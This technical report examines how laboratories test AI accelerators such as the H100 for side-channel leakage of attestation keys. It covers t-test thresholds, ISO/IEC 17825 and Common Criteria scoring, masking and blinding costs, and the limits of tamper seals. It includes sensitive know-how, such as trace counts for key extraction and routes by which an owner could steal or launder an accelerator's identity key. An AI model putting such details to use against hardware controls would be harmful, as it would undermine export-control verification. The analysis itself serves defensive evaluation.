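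No other NVIDIA product appeared on NIST's public lists of modules under review or under test. NIST (2026) displayed 173 modules under review on 26 November, and NIST's *IUT List* (2026) displayed 225 under test on 28 November. The two lists hid nine more modules in total, which could include a Blackwell GPU.

The lists also have no entries under the names of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's Instinct accelerators. A security chip inside one of these products could have a certificate under a different name. Google, for instance, has a certificate for a module called Titan-BPN, and Rambus has one for a root of trust that it licenses to chip designers.

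The closest thing to an AI accelerator on the testing list is AMD's Versal ACAP, listed since August 2025. It is a reconfigurable chip, and some versions have circuits for AI. An entry shows only that the vendor has a contract with an accredited laboratory and has delivered the module and its documents. NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it until the laboratory submits a report.

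## How laboratories test for leakage

A laboratory can test for side-channel leakage in two ways. In leakage detection, it records thousands of traces and uses statistics to check whether they vary with the data the chip is processing, without trying to recover a key. In an attack-based evaluation, it tries to recover the key and rates how difficult that was. ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for leakage tests, relies mainly on detection, and the CMVP hasn't approved its tests. Common Criteria evaluators carry out attacks.

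### The fixed-against-random test

Researchers at Cryptography Research, a company now part of Rambus, presented the best-known detection test at a NIST workshop in 2011. The laboratory loads a key into the chip, then has it encrypt one fixed input thousands of times and thousands of random inputs. The laboratory should shuffle the fixed and random inputs together so that a slow change in temperature affects both groups equally. If the chip's power use doesn't depend on the data, the two groups of power measurements should have the same average at every instant, apart from noise.

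To decide whether a difference is more than noise, the laboratory calculates Welch's t-statistic at each instant:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average measurements in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. By convention, the chip fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any instant.

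Suppose that at one instant the fixed group averages 50.4 millivolts and the random group 50.0, and both have a standard deviation of 5. With 5,000 traces in each group, the denominator is 0.1 and t is 4.0, so the chip passes. With 10,000 in each group, the denominator falls to 0.071 and t rises to 5.7, so it fails. The result changes because the laboratory collected more traces, even though the chip leaks by the same amount in both cases.

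*Rosita++* (2021), a paper on removing leaks from cryptographic code, gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the threshold of 4.5. For normally distributed noise, the rate is closer to 6.8 in a million per measured point. A long trace can contain a million points, so if the points are independent, a chip with no leak will produce about seven false alarms.

A laboratory can limit false alarms by raising the threshold. To keep the overall risk at 5% across a million points, it needs a threshold of about 5.45. The 2011 guidelines instead called for a second set of traces, and the chip failed only if both sets crossed the threshold at the same instant and in the same direction. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), calculated that this rule makes a false failure very unlikely even when traces are millions of points long.

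Laboratories can also cause false alarms by checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks conclusive. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) randomly sorted electromagnetic recordings from a microcontroller into two groups, so that any alarm had to be false. They got a false alarm in 0.0–4.7% of trials when they checked once at the end, and in 2.7–12.9% when they checked repeatedly. They also tested a statistical method that allows a laboratory to check as often as it likes, but it needed roughly twice as many recordings to detect a weak leak. All their recordings came from one device, so the percentages may not hold for other chips.

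Missed leaks should worry a regulator more than false alarms, which mostly hurt the manufacturer. The test can miss a leak even with plenty of traces. In an example from Standaert (2018), the fixed input makes the chip store the byte 00001111, which contains four 1s, the same as the average for random bytes. The fixed and random groups therefore have the same average power use, even though each trace reveals how many 1s the chip stored. Standaert points out that this isn't a serious problem in a long trace, because the chip handles many other values and some of their averages will differ.

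Masking, a countermeasure that splits each secret value into random shares, makes leakage harder to detect. In a properly masked chip, the average measurement at any single instant doesn't depend on the secret, so an attacker has to combine measurements from several instants. The basic t-test examines one instant at a time, so it can't detect the leakage such an attacker would use. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) describes a masked AES program published by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Preliminary tests found no leak in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert then needed fewer than 2,000 traces to narrow the 128-bit key to under 2^32 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

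Bronchain and Standaert had the program's source code and knew the random shares while building their model of the chip. The attack is much harder without those advantages, which an accelerator's owner wouldn't normally have, although a government might obtain the design documents.

### What ISO/IEC 17825 requires

The second edition of ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), is for modules that seek Level 3 or 4. It has three classes of test, which the laboratory should run in order:

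1. For timing analysis, the laboratory measures how long the operation takes with different keys and the same input, then with different inputs and the same key. The module fails if the time depends on either.
2. For simple power or electromagnetic analysis, the laboratory looks for a visible sequence of operations in the traces. The module fails only if the sequence reveals the secret.
3. For differential analysis, the laboratory collects many traces and tests them statistically. The module fails if there is a significant leak that depends on the secret.

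A laboratory can fail a module on timing or differential analysis without recovering a key. It may need the manufacturer's documents to interpret a differential result, because a t-test also detects differences caused by data that aren't secret, such as the encrypted output.

The first edition, from 2016, set fixed limits for each level:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces for differential analysis | 10,000 | 100,000 |
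| Maximum recording time for one test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum recording time overall | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Alignment of traces by the laboratory | Not attempted | Attempted |

Accounts of the 2016 pass mark differ. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives it as a t-value of 4.5. Whitnall and Oswald report that the standard accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2. They calculated that, at that risk, a leak-free chip would be more likely than not to fail once its traces were 600 points long, even with the second set of traces as a check.

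They also examined how often the test would miss a real leak. For this they used the effect size, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the millivolt example, d is 0.4/5, or 0.08. Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three devices and found that the smallest effects they could exploit were around 0.04. To detect an effect at one point, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it, a laboratory needs a total of

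N = 4 × (1.96 + 1.645)² / d²

traces, or roughly 52/d². For an effect of 0.04, that is about 32,500. The Level 4 count was therefore sufficient and the Level 3 count was not. A real chip may leak at many points, which gives the laboratory more chances to notice. In an example with about 30 leaking points, Level 3 fell just short of a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Much smaller effects can also matter. Researchers have attacked masked hardware with as many as 500 million traces. To detect an effect of 0.001, a laboratory would need about 52 million traces, 520 times the Level 4 count.

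The revision seems to have addressed most of the criticism about error rates. Saarinen describes a 2021 working draft in which each level has a target effect size, 0.04 for Level 3 and 0.01 for Level 4. The laboratory chooses its acceptable risks of false alarms and missed leaks, and calculates the number of traces and the threshold from those. The draft also corrects for the number of points in a trace. The 2024 edition still has laboratories calculate the number of traces, so it probably kept this approach, though the final values may differ.

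With the draft's targets, a trace of a million points and a 5% risk of each kind of error, the formula gives about 126,000 traces for Level 3 and 2 million for Level 4. These are 13 and 20 times the 2016 counts, so the test would be considerably stronger.

The revision did much less about leaks that the test can't detect. Laboratories still don't have to try attacks that combine measurements from several instants, or template attacks, in which the attacker first builds a detailed model using a similar chip. ISO/IEC acknowledges this and rates the assurance its method can provide as "low to medium". It considers high assurance unachievable because the laboratory tests the module from outside, without using details of its design.

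### Post-quantum algorithms

NIST is moving US agencies to post-quantum algorithms, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. Saarinen examined how well the ISO tests would work on these algorithms and found that the obvious version, comparing a fixed key with random keys, gives misleading failures.

A post-quantum private key often contains values that anyone can derive from the public key. A private key for Dilithium, a signature scheme, contains several of these values and two lists of secret numbers. If the laboratory changes the whole key between traces, the public values change too. The test then detects them and the chip fails, although an attacker would learn nothing useful from them.

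Saarinen's solution is to construct artificial pairs of keys with the same public values but different secret ones. A chip may reject these keys as inconsistent, so the manufacturer may have to provide a special way to load them. Saarinen recommends that laboratories share standard sets of test keys so that they all run the same test.

An implementation that passes could still be vulnerable. Researchers used the t-test to check a protected version of SABER, another post-quantum scheme, and others later attacked that version with a neural network. Saarinen concludes that these tests can show that countermeasures exist but don't really measure how difficult an attack would be.

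### How Common Criteria evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria evaluations try to measure how difficult attacks are. For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators give points to each attack that works, with more for harder attacks. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points tables, which follow those the smart-card industry already used. The main factors are the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips they need and their equipment.

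Evaluators score each factor twice. They first score the work of developing the attack, then the work of repeating it on another chip with written instructions. Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that used correlation analysis to extract an AES key from a security chip:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
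| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points in total. In ENISA's tables, a score of 25 to 30 means the chip resists attackers of moderate ability, and 31 or more means it resists highly capable ones. AVA_VAN 5, the top grade of attack testing, requires the higher rating, so this chip would fail.

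Six of the 26 points come from the secrecy of the design. "Critical" knowledge is information that only certain teams inside the manufacturer can see. If somebody published it, the same attack would score 20 and the chip's rating would drop two grades. A regulator worried about a foreign intelligence service might want to leave those points out.

Cheaper equipment also lowers the score. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price and generally treats anything up to €10,000 as standard. If the attack needed only standard equipment, Thiebeauld's example would lose four more points. A chip's resistance can therefore fall to a lower grade over the years without any change to the chip.

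The scoring also depends on assumptions about how people use the product. In ENISA's example, a card's issuer deactivates it within days of a reported loss, so evaluators can treat an attack that takes a week to extract the key as not practical. The owner of a smuggled accelerator won't report it lost, so evaluators would have to allow for an attacker with months or years. If all chips share the secret, ENISA awards no points for repeating the attack, and Thiebeauld's example would then score only 17.

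### What each method can prove

A failed t-test, unless it is a false alarm, shows that a chip's power use depends on its data, but not that anyone could recover a key. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports a clear leak in 3 million traces from a microcontroller with several countermeasures, and covers key extraction as a separate stage. A pass means only that the laboratory found no evidence of a leak in the traces it collected.

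A successful attack is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one, because the evaluator has the key, or has part of it and can show how to get the rest. An unsuccessful attack shows only that a particular team failed in the time available. The score of the easiest known attack is an upper limit on the chip's resistance, since someone may later find an easier one.

Leakage detection takes less time and is more repeatable than attack testing. A laboratory can largely automate the recording, which the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 limited to 12 days even at Level 4. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip for AVA_VAN 5 to take about three person-months. Guilley (2015) describes a trade-off between a reproducible test and an evaluation that leaves room for new ideas but depends on the evaluator's skill. The manufacturer can also challenge the scores given to attacks, and if the parties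 can't agree, the certification body decides.

Published attacks are an imperfect guide for evaluators. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) reviewed 83 papers on side channels in processor components such as caches, and found an average of 5.72 flaws per paper in how the attacks were evaluated. Small changes to the target could alter the results significantly. Those attacks work through software, so the finding may not apply fully to power analysis, but evaluators should be careful about applying a trace count from one chip to another.

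The list of attacks that Common Criteria evaluators must consider for smart cards is confidential. Secrecy keeps instructions away from criminals, but it also means a regulator can't check whether the list includes a particular attack. Azouaoui and colleagues question whether any such list can represent the best attack available, which might be a combination nobody has added yet. They suggest giving evaluators every advantage at first, including the source code, the keys and the chip's random numbers. The evaluators would then estimate how much harder the attack becomes as they remove each advantage. This approach would suit a case where the adversary may be a government, provided the manufacturer cooperated.

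### Why certified chips still leaked

TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK both exploited leaks of k, the random number that a chip picks for each ECDSA signature. A laboratory could easily miss this kind of leak if it varied only the key and the message. Because k changes with each signature, the average signing time could be the same for every key and message even if the time for each signature depended on k.

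A laboratory that knows the test key can avoid this problem by calculating k from each signature, sorting the traces by k, and comparing the groups. This takes little extra work, but evaluators have to think of it themselves. Common Criteria evaluators are free to run this test, but those who examined STMicroelectronics' TPM either didn't find the leak or didn't consider it serious enough.

A certificate also describes a chip's resistance only as of the evaluation date. Attacks improve afterwards, as TPM-Fail did. If evaluators had found that leak earlier and scored it by the methods known then, they could have rated it as much harder to exploit than it later became.

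### Testing an accelerator

Under ISO/IEC 17825, laboratories measure at the module's certified boundary. If that boundary includes an accelerator's whole circuit board, a laboratory could follow the standard and measure only at the board's edge. But an owner can remove the heat sink and hold a coil against the chip package, where the signal is probably much stronger. Drawing the boundary tightly around the chip would make the test more demanding and more relevant.

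Noise inside the package can also hide a leak from the laboratory that an owner could find. Suppose the signing engine alone leaks with an effect size of 0.04, and the other circuits make the noise ten times larger. The effect size falls to 0.004, and detecting it at one point takes about 3.2 million traces instead of 32,500. At the assumed rate of one report per second, recording them takes 38 days. A laboratory working to the 2016 limits for Level 4 would have stopped after one day and passed the chip, but an owner could keep recording. The 2021 draft wouldn't have helped, because its target for Level 4 was an effect size of 0.01. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has published the real figure for an H100.

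The identity key is even harder to test. At the assumed two minutes per reset, a laboratory gets 720 traces in 24 hours, while an owner could collect about 65,000 in three months. ISO/IEC also counts a test as passed if the laboratory can't finish it because the module limits how many times it will repeat an operation. This is fair only if the limit also stops an attacker, who may be able to get around it or wait for it to expire.

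The ISO method also covers only leakage during cryptographic operations, not emissions while a key travels along the chip's internal wiring. An H100 has to read its secret from fuses before using it, and the standard wouldn't require a laboratory to examine that step.

Most of these problems are manageable if the manufacturer helps. It could provide a signal that marks the start of each signature, keep the AI cores idle during the test, and supply test firmware that signs repeatedly with a known key. Common Criteria already has rules for such special samples. NVIDIA could also have a laboratory test the signing engine separately on a small test chip, though the result might not apply exactly to the full GPU.

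In a Common Criteria evaluation, a large package could raise the score. ENISA allows up to six extra points if an attacker has to remove a package that is difficult to remove and the manufacturer has included it in the evaluated product. The full six points would raise Thiebeauld's example from 26 to 32, enough to pass at AVA_VAN 5. But an attacker who can measure through the package or on the supply line doesn't have to remove it, so the evaluators would need to try those routes first.

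The smart-card tables may not suit a whole accelerator board. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate scoring system for larger equipment, with an extra factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. The owner of an export-controlled accelerator has a practically unlimited window to attack it, so this factor shouldn't add any points.

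Data-centre companies also have their own review scheme, S.A.F.E., run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Independent security firms review the firmware of devices, including roots of trust, and may find a missing signature check or code whose running time depends on a secret. But the review concentrates on firmware, and nobody can tell from reading code how strongly a finished chip's power use depends on its key.

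## Countermeasures and what they cost

A side-channel attack needs a signal that depends on the key, a way to predict that signal, and enough traces. A chip designer can interfere with any of these. NVIDIA hasn't published which defences the H100's signing engine has, so the best-documented examples come from two open-source roots of trust. Caliptra is a block that chip makers can build into a larger chip, and OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip.

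### Constant-time code, noise and shuffling

Constant-time code removes the timing differences that TPM-Fail and Minerva exploited. Caliptra uses a method called the Montgomery ladder for elliptic-curve multiplication, according to CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that publishes Caliptra's specification. The ladder performs the same operations whether a bit of the secret is 0 or 1.

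Designers can hide the signal from power and electromagnetic measurements by adding noise, inserting random delays or shuffling independent operations. Suppose a chip performs 64 operations in random order and an attacker targets one of them. At any given instant, that operation appears in only one trace in 64. If the attacker uses measurements from a single instant, the correlation falls to 1/64 of its unshuffled value and the attack needs 4,096 times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the measurements from all 64 instants, the sum always includes the target operation, along with noise from the other 63. The correlation then falls only to about an eighth, and the attack needs about 64 times as many traces.

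Hiding is useful but rarely enough by itself. *MaskedNet* (2019), an early attempt to protect neural-network hardware, relied on hiding for one part of the circuit, and the leak was detectable with 40,000 traces on a low-noise test board. Korkikian broke the Nuvoton TPM even though it performed some operations in random order.

### Masking

Masking makes the attacker's predictions fail by splitting each secret value into random shares and computing on the shares without recombining them. To mask a single secret bit, the chip picks a random bit as one share and sets the other share to 0 if the secret and random bits match, or 1 if they differ.

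| Secret bit | Random share | Other share | Total number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In two-share masking, each share of a secret bit is 1 half the time whatever the bit is, so measuring one share reveals nothing about the secret. If the chip handles both shares at the same instant, the total number of 1s averages one whether the secret is 0 or 1, but it varies only when the secret is 0, so an attacker can recover the bit from the spread of the measurements. If the chip handles the shares at different instants, the attacker subtracts the average from each measurement and multiplies the results together. Cryptographers call both methods second-order attacks and call two-share masking first-order protection.

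Noise makes these attacks expensive, because the attacker has to combine several noisy measurements. If the correlation for a single share is r, it falls to r² when the attacker combines two shares and r³ for three. The rule of thumb for trace counts then gives:

| Correlation for one share | Traces without masking | With two shares | With three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (quiet chip) | 95 | 427 | 1,756 |
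| 0.1 (noisier chip) | 2,750 | 277,000 | 27.7 million |

Each extra share multiplies the work by about four on the quiet chip and by a hundred on the noisier one. At the assumed rate of one report per second, collecting 27.7 million traces would take more than ten months. A determined owner might spend that long on one H100, but probably not on each of 2,400.

### Glitches and weak random numbers

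These figures assume that no single measurement depends on more than one share, but real circuits can violate that. Signals reach a logic gate along paths of different lengths, so the gate's output may flicker before it settles. If the gate combines shares, these flickers, called glitches, can depend on several shares at once. Designers prevent this by adding fresh random bits to partial results and holding them in registers until they settle, which takes extra area and clock cycles.

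Even specialists make mistakes with masking. *Smooth Passage with the Guards* (Gigerl, Klug et al., 2024) describes a masked multiplier from 2016 whose three-share version should have resisted an attacker who combined two measurements. In 2019, other researchers showed that glitches broke this protection. The paper's repair needs a third more random bits.

Poor random numbers can do similar damage. If the random share were always 0, the other share would be the secret. If the random share is 0 in 60% of cases, the other share matches the secret in 60% of cases, and an attacker can again measure a single share, with a fifth of the original correlation. On the noisier chip in the table, breaking two-share masking would then take about 69,000 traces instead of 277,000. If the original correlation were 0.01, the number would fall from 2.8 billion to 7 million.

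Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine computes the random values for its masking from a seed, and CHIPS Alliance requires the firmware to supply a different seed for every operation. A firmware bug that repeats a seed could therefore weaken the masking, although a counter inside the engine adds some variation.

### Blinding signature secrets

An elliptic-curve signature has two secrets to protect, the private key d and the number k that the chip uses for one signature. To protect k, designers can use a convenient property of the arithmetic. The chip has to multiply a fixed point G on the curve by k, and there is a public number N for which N × G is zero. For any whole number m, therefore,

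(k + m × N) × G = k × G

The chip picks a random m and multiplies by k + m × N instead of k. The result is the same, but the number it processes changes every time. In Caliptra, k has 384 bits and m has 192, so the blinded number has 576 bits and the multiplication takes 50% longer.

Blinding is especially important in Caliptra because the engine calculates k from the private key and the message. Calculating k this way protects the chip from a faulty random number generator, which could otherwise produce a guessable k. But if an owner requests the same report repeatedly, the engine uses the same k each time, and the owner could average away the measurement noise. With blinding, the chip processes a different number on each repetition.

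CHIPS Alliance found that correlation analysis needs few traces when the chip multiplies d by the public number x, so the engine splits d into random shares first. This adds little to signing time because the step is very short.

### Limits on key use

A designer can also limit how many traces an attacker can collect from one key. A lifetime cap would eventually stop honest owners from using the chip, but the chip could instead replace its attestation key at intervals. For example, it could make a new key after every 1,000 reports, certify it with its identity key, and store the certificate so that a reset doesn't trigger another signature. At one report per second, the identity key would sign about 86 times a day, compared with 720 if each reset triggered a signature and the owner kept resetting the chip. At 86 signatures a day, collecting 277,000 traces of the identity key would take almost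 nine years.

Limiting how many times a key can be used before it is retired would take little chip area, but the chip would need rewritable memory that the owner can't roll back to an earlier count. Verifiers would have to reject retired keys, or an attacker could keep using an extracted one. The limit also has to stay below the number of traces that future attacks will need, which is hard to predict, as the later improvement on TPM-Fail showed.

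### Measured costs

OpenTitan's *AES HWIP Technical Specification* gives the overhead of masking AES with two shares, and Caliptra uses the same AES circuit. Gigerl and colleagues built a three-share version. Caliptra's Adams Bridge block runs ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum signature algorithm. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* compares the block with and without protection.

| Design | Protection | Cost | Traces in leakage tests |
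|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan AES | Two shares | 56 clock cycles per block instead of 12 | 1 million, with some leaks |
| Gigerl and colleagues' AES | Three shares | 102,000 gates, 51 cycles and 3,200 random bits per block | 100 million, no leak |
| Caliptra elliptic-curve engine | Blinding and masking | 50% longer multiplication, negligible area | 20,000 to 200,000, with some points over the limit |
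| Adams Bridge ML-DSA | Some steps masked, others shuffled | 3.1 times the area, 38% more cycles per signing round | 1 million on selected steps, no leak |

Random number generators also take up chip area. The design by Gigerl and colleagues reuses randomness within the cipher, so it needs only one generator and 116,600 gates in total. A version with the repaired multipliers and no reuse needs ten generators and 176,200 gates.

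All these tests used FPGAs, so finished chips may behave differently. CHIPS Alliance tested the AES circuit with its masks switched off and saw clear leaks within 100,000 traces. With the masks on, a few leaks remained after 1 million. CHIPS Alliance attributes the remaining leaks to data that aren't secret and to the way an FPGA packs the shares' circuits together. This explanation is plausible, but a manufacturer should confirm it on the finished chip.

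The elliptic-curve tests are less reassuring. CHIPS Alliance used only 20,000 traces to test whether signing leaks the private key, and at one report per second an owner could collect that many in six hours. In a separate test with 64,000 traces and varying messages, it raised the pass limit from 4.5 to 7 because each trace has about 5 million points. A limit of about 5.7 would have kept the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%. Six points still exceeded 7 in a step labelled "inv_q". This step is apparently a modular inversion, the kind of operation that leaked in EUCLEAK. CHIPS Alliance nevertheless concluded that there was no leakage. These points may not be exploitable, but they need a longer test.

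### Overhead for a whole accelerator

Side-channel protection increases the area of Adams Bridge from 0.0366 to 0.114 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of Adams Bridge's designers at Microsoft, gives the overhead as sixfold, apparently because it excludes the memory, which stays the same size. The added area, about 0.08 square millimetres, is 0.01% of an AI accelerator with an assumed area of 800 square millimetres. Protection also increases the average signing time from 0.27 to 0.37 milliseconds, a difference too small for anyone waiting for an attestation report to notice.

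Masking adds a similarly small proportion of logic to an ordinary processor core. *CryptRISC* (2026) describes a core with masked cryptographic instructions that needed only 1.86% more logic cells than the original. An accelerator maker can't reasonably cite chip area as an objection to masking, though a smart-card maker with a tiny, cheap chip may have good reasons to economise on it.

Engineering time is a more serious cost, since specialists have to design the protection and test it on each new chip. If this work cost $10 million (an invented figure) and the company sold a million accelerators, it would add $10 to the cost of each. A company that sold only a few thousand would find the expense much harder to justify, although an open-source design would save some of the work.

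The argument also depends on what the root of trust contains. To protect attestation, the hardened area has to include the signing engine, the fuses, the wiring that carries their contents, and the circuits that derive keys. It doesn't have to include the engines that encrypt data travelling between the GPU and the server, because their session keys can't sign reports. A hospital worried about an operator with a probe might want those engines protected too, which would require more hardware. OpenTitan's masked AES takes about five cycles per round instead of one, so an accelerator would need roughly five times as many AES circuits to keep the same speed, and each would be larger than an unmasked one. Hardening the GPU would not prevent attacks on the server's processor, such as TEE.fail.

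### Post-quantum signatures

From 1 January 2027, new products that provide cryptographic protection in US national security systems must, with some exceptions, use a set of algorithms that includes ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA is the standardised form of Dilithium. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, explains that designers can't simply reuse their elliptic-curve defences, because those protect essentially one large operation, while ML-DSA consists of many dissimilar steps and may need a dozen different masked components. Some steps need the secret split into shares that add up to it and others need shares that combine bit by bit, so the chip also has to convert between the two without exposing the secret.

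The core of an ML-DSA signature is

z = y + c × s

where s is part of the private key, y is a secret used for one signature, and c is a challenge calculated partly from the message. All four are long lists of numbers. The chip discards z and tries again if it might reveal something about s, which takes 3.85 rounds on average. Signing time therefore varies even in a well-designed chip.

The product c × s is an obvious target because c is public and changes with each signature while s stays the same. *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* describes an attack on this product in an early, unprotected version of Adams Bridge on an FPGA. The attack recovered parts of the secret key from 10,000 traces, which would take less than three hours to collect at one signature per second. The paper suggests that adding fresh randomness to each signature would greatly weaken the attack.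 This seems optimistic, because anyone can still work out c from the finished signature.

The protected version masks this multiplication and the first stage of the calculation that follows, but only shuffles the later stages. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports no first-order leakage in the design's critical parts in up to 1 million traces. Saarinen simulated 11,000 signatures on a May 2025 release and found a very large leak (t-value 185) where the chip loads the private key, which isn't masked at that point. The two results are compatible because the designers' published tests concentrated on the multiplication and the stages after it.

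Saarinen didn't recover a key. A simulation has no noise, and the real circuit moves many bits at once, so an attacker would learn relatively little about each one. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, also found weaknesses without extracting a key. The shuffling allows only 64 orders per stage, and a partly masked section failed a simulated leakage test. They had reported a pass in earlier versions of the paper, and the tested section included an unmasked stage, so the failure is weak evidence against the masking itself. The vendor regards some of the criticised points as deliberate trade-offs, according to *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026).

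One of those trade-offs, leaving key generation unmasked in Adams Bridge, may matter for attestation. Its designers argue that correlation analysis can't work there because the attacker can't vary the input. But one mode, used for signing firmware measurements, regenerates the private key from a seed for every signature. An owner who requested thousands of reports could record the same unmasked calculation each time and average away the noise. The owner might then recover the key with a template built on a similar chip, though this attack hasn't been demonstrated.

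The developers of OpenTitan, a project managed by the nonprofit company lowRISC, chose broader protection. lowRISC's *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes a program that keeps sensitive values in two shares throughout. A signing round takes about 800,000 cycles, compared with 36,700 in Adams Bridge. At 200 MHz, an average signature would take about 16 milliseconds, still fast enough for attestation. lowRISC has checked the masking hardware mathematically but hasn't yet measured the complete program for leaks.

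Protecting ML-DSA will probably take less hardware and time in the future. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) redesigns one masked step of Adams Bridge to use 86.7% fewer logic cells and run 12 times faster. The redesigned step showed no first-order leakage in more than 1 million traces.

It is hard to tell which AI accelerators, if any, contain these designs. Saarinen lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among Caliptra's developers, and reports that version 1.0 is already in commercial data-centre chips. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) dates version 2.0, the first with Adams Bridge, to October 2024. The H100 went on sale about two years before that, and NVIDIA's involvement in Caliptra is weak evidence of what that chip contains.

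### Faults, firmware flaws and chips already sold

Masking doesn't stop an attacker from making a chip skip a check. Saarinen found a possible example in the way Caliptra verifies ML-DSA signatures on firmware. A single yes-or-no result would be easy to flip with a fault, so the Adams Bridge block outputs 64 bytes instead, and the firmware compares them with the first 64 bytes of the signature. But when the block rejected a malformed signature early, it output 64 zero bytes, so a forged signature that began with 64 zero bytes would have matched. Caliptra's developers added a firmware check for this in March 2025, but Saarinen argues that an attacker could skip that check with a voltage glitch. He couldn't test the attack because the firmware was unfinished.

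Fault protection for ML-DSA is generally less mature than masking. lowRISC hasn't yet added it to OpenTitan's program. The chip could verify each signature before releasing it, so that an attacker never receives a faulty one.

Firmware flaws can bypass masking, as Shen and Qin's attack on AMD showed. Caliptra reduces this risk with a key vault, which lets the signing hardware load a key without exposing it to the firmware. Malicious firmware could still use the hardware to sign a false report, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

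Whether a manufacturer can repair chips already in use depends on where the weakness is. Intel fixed its TPM's timing leak with a firmware update, but nobody can patch Adams Bridge, because it is a fixed circuit. lowRISC can correct OpenTitan's ML-DSA program, but the program needs up to 32 KiB of data memory, and the first OpenTitan chips have 4 KiB for it. NVIDIA hasn't published how much of the H100's signing runs in firmware, so outsiders can't tell whether an update could add blinding or masking.

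Moving existing H100s to post-quantum signatures would be harder still. A chip can generate an ML-DSA key from a 32-byte seed, so NVIDIA might be able to derive the seed from the secret already fused into each chip. NVIDIA would then have to certify new public keys for chips that customers already hold. The only proof that a new key came from a genuine chip would be a signature from the chip's old identity key, so a smuggler who had extracted the old key could use it to get his own key certified.

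## What tamper evidence detects and what it misses

Designers have to build masking and blinding into a chip, but a regulator can put a seal on an H100 that is already in a data centre. The seal helps against key theft only if the attack disturbs it and an inspector notices the disturbance.

### How seals, coatings and enclosures record interference

*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) counts a seal as defeated if someone opens it and then closes or replaces it without an inspector noticing. Tearing the seal off doesn't count, because the inspector will see that it's missing.

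Every seal therefore needs a unique feature that the inspector can compare with a record from the day of installation. On a cheap label, the feature is a printed serial number, which is easy to copy. Johnston and Warner also designed seals with random patterns. In one, the installer places magnets of different strengths at random inside a container, and the inspector measures the magnetic field from outside. Another is a box of beads, which the inspector checks by flipping between an old photograph and a new one. Any bead that has moved appears to jump.

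An opaque coating hides a circuit and shows scratches. Potting fills the space around the circuit with hard resin, so an attacker has to drill or dissolve it. The inspector needs a clear view of the resin to check for holes, or for fresh resin that doesn't match the old. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a page from the manual for its hardware security modules, explains that the resin in one model, the nShield Edge, would count as tamper evidence if anyone could inspect it. A sealed case hides the resin, so the customer has to rely on the seal on the case. A seal on an H100's package would also be hidden, because the heat sink covers the package.

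A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to repair or replace the seal. Tamper response avoids this by erasing the keys at once. Johnston and Warner's "anti-evidence" seals similarly store a secret at installation and erase it when someone opens them, so the intruder would have to put back a secret he doesn't know. The drawbacks include battery life, false alarms and, according to Johnston and Warner, customers' lack of interest in better seals.

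### How often people defeat seals

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to defeat seals. An early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia), reported defeating all 94 seals examined. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) put the team's total at 244. The most expensive of these cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal by one well-practised person using low-tech methods.

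| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals were hardly any better. On average, an extra dollar on the price added 0.3 seconds to the attack.

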